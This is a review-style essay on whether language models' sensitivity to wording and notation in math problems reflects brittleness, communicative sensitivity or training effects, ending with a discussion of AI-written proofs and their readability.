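A valid solution to the problem about Mark's trees works for any person and any kind of object, because no step uses the name. A model that follows such a solution will get the same result with a new name. If the result changes, something else must have influenced it. That could be a random slip, but if the change persists over repeated runs, the model is probably relying on a cue that is irrelevant to the solution and may fail on other problems.

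There is also a practical complaint. Someone who types in a problem once can't tell whether another wording would have worked better, and models are poor judges of this too. In *Same Task, Different Statement*, accuracy fell when GPT-4o chose the wording. Experience with one model may not help with the next, either. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of a 13-billion-parameter model that differed only in their last round of training, on 60,000 examples unrelated to counting. Which kinds of item the model counted well shifted with the data, in no pattern the researchers could find. (They used few lists of each kind, so some of those shifts may be noise.)

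Mirzadeh and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion. They define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, and they hypothesise that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Elsewhere they are more careful, granting that models do more than memorise words and can match abstract patterns of reasoning. They end by saying that what models do "may be more akin to" sophisticated pattern matching.

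GSM-Symbolic reports that as conditions were added to a problem, the number of steps grew steadily but accuracy fell faster and faster, and it interprets this as a sign of pattern matching. But the added conditions were not equally hard. In the paper's example about the price of a phone call, the last condition is a 25% discount that applies only to bills over $10, so the solver has to work out the bill, compare it with $10 and then reduce it. Also, o1-preview lost no accuracy with two extra conditions.

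Ríos-García and colleagues hold that if a model's counting depends on what the items are, the model is only approximating an algorithm. That is a demanding standard. A person counting a long list by eye might well do worse with chemical names than with city names, and we would still say they know how to count.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) defends a narrower claim, that models lack "robust competence" in many language and reasoning tasks, so a high test score is a poor guide to how they will do on other problems. This is much harder to dispute, because it doesn't depend on any view about what reasoning is. It requires only evidence that harmless changes cause errors, and there is plenty of that for the models of 2024 and 2025. It is still unclear how many errors such changes cause, and in which models.

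### The Communicative Math Hypothesis

Boguraev and colleagues begin with the premise that people write mathematics for other people. A proof has to follow from its assumptions, but its author also wants a reader to understand and remember it.

Their next premise is that a writer's choice between equivalent expressions, such as 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3), conveys something. The paper doesn't say what the difference conveys, but it could be a hint about how to solve an equation. Writing 3(x + 3) = 12 suggests dividing by 3 first, while writing 3x + 9 = 12 suggests subtracting 9 first, though both lead to x = 1.

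They then argue that language models pick up such regularities from text, citing their experiments on the order of equations and proofs. Those experiments support the premise for regularities in order, at least in small models and familiar formulas.

The last premise is that people who work with these systems need them to have this knowledge. Good teachers choose how to present a problem so that it tests the intended idea, and they can spot a misunderstanding from how a pupil talks about the mathematics. An AI tutor would have to do the same. In research, a system that proves theorems but can't convey its methods would be of limited benefit, so Boguraev and colleagues recommend proof assistants that are sensitive to how people write proofs.

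Programs that work with symbols are correct and robust in a way that language models alone are not, and the paper says, "We are not arguing that future AI math systems should lose these qualities". It argues for adding communicative sensitivity, and suggests hybrid systems that write steps for people to read while a formal checker verifies the work.

This limit removes much of the conflict with the critics, but not all of it. The same paper lists variable names, extraneous information and the phrasing of prompts as areas where apparent brittleness may consist of "possible features, and not bugs", but it gives no way to tell which cases are features and which are bugs. The premises alone also don't justify that claim. If readers use conventions, it follows that a tutor should notice whether a pupil wrote 3x + 9 or 3(x + 3), but not that the tutor's answer should ever depend on which form the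 pupil used.

### Answer, method or style

Whether a case counts as a flaw depends mostly on what changed in the model's output and whether the edited text carried information relevant to the task.

| What changes | The edit carried no relevant information | The edit carried relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model gets 25 for Mark's trees and 27 for Aisha's roses. This is brittleness. | The model predicts a different deflection when "width" and "depth" trade places. This is correct. |
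| Method | The model adds 13 and 12 for Aisha, and 12 and 13 for Mark. This is harmless. | The model divides first when it sees 3(x + 3) = 12. This is sensible. |
| Style | The model explains Aisha's problem at greater length. This matters little. | A tutor replies in the notation the pupil used. This is useful. |

Most of the evidence for a flaw belongs in the top left cell, as do the small average losses from new names and the much larger losses from distractors. The evidence for the Communicative Math Hypothesis is mostly about method and style. For instance, GPT-4o tends to recover an equation in its original order, which leaves the solution unchanged. So both sides can be right about their own experiments, and the dispute is about how far each side's conclusion extends to the other's experiments.

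A change of method can still make the model less accurate. If an unfamiliar form leads it to use a longer method, it has more chances to make a mistake and reach a wrong answer.

The cases that are hardest to judge are those where the text seems to give relevant information but doesn't, as in the question about the donated loaves. If many careful human readers would make the same mistake, the fault lies more with the question than with the model, but nobody has measured how many would.

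### An effect of training on text

McCoy and colleagues offer a third view, that sensitivity to wording is an expected result of training rather than a failure to reason or a skill. They compare it to the human taste for sweet and fatty food, which helped when such food was scarce but does harm now that it is plentiful. Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so the model should do better when the correct output is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

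"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. With a shift of 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter twice returns it to where it began. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when it turned gibberish into ordinary English and 21% when it turned ordinary English into gibberish. This suggests that the likelihood of the text a model has to write matters more than that of the text it reads.

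McCoy and colleagues didn't test renamed variables, but their account fits the results on names fairly well. A new name in a school problem should do little harm, because "Aisha" and "roses" are ordinary words and the answer is still 25. The losses were larger in Putnam problems with garbled names, where the model has to write strings like "qzxwvtnp" throughout its solution. Misleading names are harder for the account to explain, because they are made of ordinary words but lowered accuracy almost as much as garbled ones. The account could still fit this result if "perimeterlength" counts as unlikely text where a radius belongs, but then it would fit either result and wouldn't predict much.

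GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how the numbers were written. It multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were in digits, 39% in lowercase words (not significantly different from digits) and 17% in words with alternating capitals.

In another experiment, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. That reminder is at least relevant, but both models also improved significantly when the prompt began with an uninformative sentence saying only that the task was to return an answer based on an input. McCoy and colleagues conclude that these systems are "primarily models of word sequences rather than idea-manipulating models".

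The researchers discuss another possible explanation for the Celsius result. The models may know how to apply the function in general but use that knowledge more readily when something prompts them to. To make it less likely that the models were simply recalling conversions, the researchers used only numbers above 500 that aren't multiples of 10. This excluded 99.8% of the Celsius–Fahrenheit pairs in a sample of Internet text, but they still couldn't rule out recall.

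In the later study by McCoy and colleagues, o1's accuracy on the shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words (100% and 99.9%), but used far more tokens on the second-letter version, which is the rarer task. The acronym result shows sensitivity without brittleness, which a test that recorded only answers would not detect.

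If this view is right, some of the failures that critics call unpredictable can be predicted, because models should fail more often when the right answer is an unusual piece of text. Knowing the cause of this weakness doesn't make it less serious, though.

### From errors to an absence of reasoning

A model's failure on a renamed problem doesn't by itself show that the model can't reason. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. To avoid assuming that models have knowledge in the human sense, Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They argue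 that researchers readily question whether a model's success reflects competence, but seldom question whether its failure reflects a lack of it.

They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence:

- **Extra demands of the task.** Asking a model which of two sentences is more grammatical often gives worse results than comparing the probabilities it assigns to them, because the question also requires it to make an explicit judgement about language.
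- **Too little computation.** A model that must answer at once may fail a problem it can solve in steps, as Llama 3.3 70B often did on GSM-Symbolic.
- **Interference.** Small networks trained on modular addition can contain a general method for it and still give wrong answers for a while, because memorised answers get in the way.

These disputes are often entirely about what counts as an extra demand. Millière and Rathkopf describe one over letter puzzles, where the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. GPT models did about as well as people, but their accuracy fell on puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The researchers who reported the original result replied that with a scrambled alphabet the solver has to count positions, which the models did badly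 without a programming tool. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the alphabet.

Several failures in mathematics seem to come from extra demands of this kind. Decoding a problem written in a zigzag is separate from doing the algebra, as is putting LaTeX into valid JSON. Copying "qzxwvtnp" correctly through three pages of proof is probably an extra demand too. But deciding which facts matter is a large part of solving a word problem, so ignoring the size of Oliver's kiwis can't be an extra demand.

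A defender of a model's competence could blame every failure on some obstacle, so that no failure would ever count against it. Researchers can test such an explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether accuracy recovers. When Python did the arithmetic for Phi-2, the model's accuracy losses on GSM-Symbolic disappeared. Showing Llama 3 8B solved examples that ignored an irrelevant clause didn't help, which is fair evidence that the model lacked something it needed.

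*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction is not meaningful for current models. People struggle with clauses nested inside one another, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", because their working memory is limited, which is a matter of performance. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences. That may be right about grammar, but in mathematics extra time often changes the result, as it did for Llama 3.3 70B.

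In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out the inference from errors. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one of them, we should lower our confidence that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. They accept this form of argument in principle but raise several difficulties with it.

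An isolated failure may have a better explanation than a lack of reasoning ability, such as the way a model reads text. People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the ability in question. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. It is also unclear how different a problem must be to count as new. A sceptic who would dismiss success on a renamed problem as recall can't also treat that problem as a fair test of reasoning. The verdict on brittleness can also depend on whether someone defines "mathematical reasoning" to include skills such as reading badly chosen notation.

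How much one failure should lower our confidence in a model's ability depends on how often a capable model would fail anyway. As an invented example, suppose we think a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If a capable model fails a renamed problem 10% of the time and an incapable one 40%, a single failure lowers the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 20%. If chance errors make a capable model fail 30% of the time, and the incapable model's rate stays the same, that probability falls only to 43%. Without repeat runs, we can't estimate how common chance errors are, which weakens the philosophical conclusion as well as the statistics.

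Grzankowski and colleagues also reject the argument that a model can't be reasoning because it only predicts the next word. Predicting how "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" continues can be a reasoning task. Training on such text doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people wouldn't meet. The undergraduates who misjudged oddly spaced equations knew the order of operations. If their errors don't show that they can't reason about algebra, similar errors alone don't show that a model can't.

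A model can be competent under ideal conditions and still get poor results under ordinary ones. The distinction between competence and performance therefore answers the claim that models can't reason, but it doesn't address the complaint that they are unreliable or help someone who needs the right answer today.

### New theorems as evidence

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the day after its release.

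These results meet the definition that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed. The goal was novel, since no proof existed to memorise, and the checker verified every logical step. One such success is also stronger evidence about whether models can reason than one failure on a renamed problem. A capable model will sometimes fail, but a system that could only match problems to remembered solutions would have almost no chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The general claim that language models can't reason mathematically is no longer defensible, though it may still be true of some of the small models from 2024 that prompted it.

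The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. A checker accepts a correct proof whatever the variables are called, and its result doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, and that the system might have no generality outside mathematics. Generality doesn't affect the verdict on mathematical reasoning, but a critic of brittleness would want to know the failure rate. Aaronson observed that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed to be retracted, while several without them had. So even systems at this level produce wrong proofs when nothing checks them.

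### Can mathematicians read the proofs?

Two years after Boguraev and colleagues raised the concern, mathematicians are complaining that real AI-written proofs don't convey their methods. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October manuscripts "dense, unreadable proofs" and compare their release to industrial pollution. They repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

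Aaronson is far more enthusiastic about the results but agrees about what is missing. He writes that mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas, which will probably take years. In an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expected that once people understood the new ideas in all 372 solutions, they would find further uses for them, some practical.

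However, the length of the Riemann proof is a poor measure of how badly models write. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said an unreleased paper version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking and that it was about 60,000. He also said that he had made the proof long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary. A mathematician who had worked on the problem for over a decade released his own proof in under 1,000 pages.

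Some of the difficulty may also be easy to fix. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes a commentator who found most of the OpenAI papers hard to read even for experts. The same commentator reports that someone asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them and got it, and wonders why OpenAI hadn't done so. If one model can find a proof and another can explain it, the solver itself needn't be sensitive to human conventions. (A clearer text may still fall short of insight. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, who is not a mathematician, compares the problem with that of understanding a computer program, which can run perfectly and still baffle its reader.)

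These comments support the claim that mathematicians need systems that communicate, but they don't justify treating wrong answers as communication. A system can write readable proofs and still answer correctly when the names in a problem change.

Research on AI writing also gives some reason to doubt that models will acquire the conventions simply by learning from human text. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) reports on a study of AI writing in general by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald, who helped propose the Communicative Math Hypothesis. They found that AI writing relies more than human writing does on dense constructions known to slow readers down. They attribute this to training that rewards models for correct and efficient answers in mathematics, code and reasoning. If they are right, a model may learn how people write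 mathematics in its first round of training, then lose part of that in the later rounds that make it better at solving problems.
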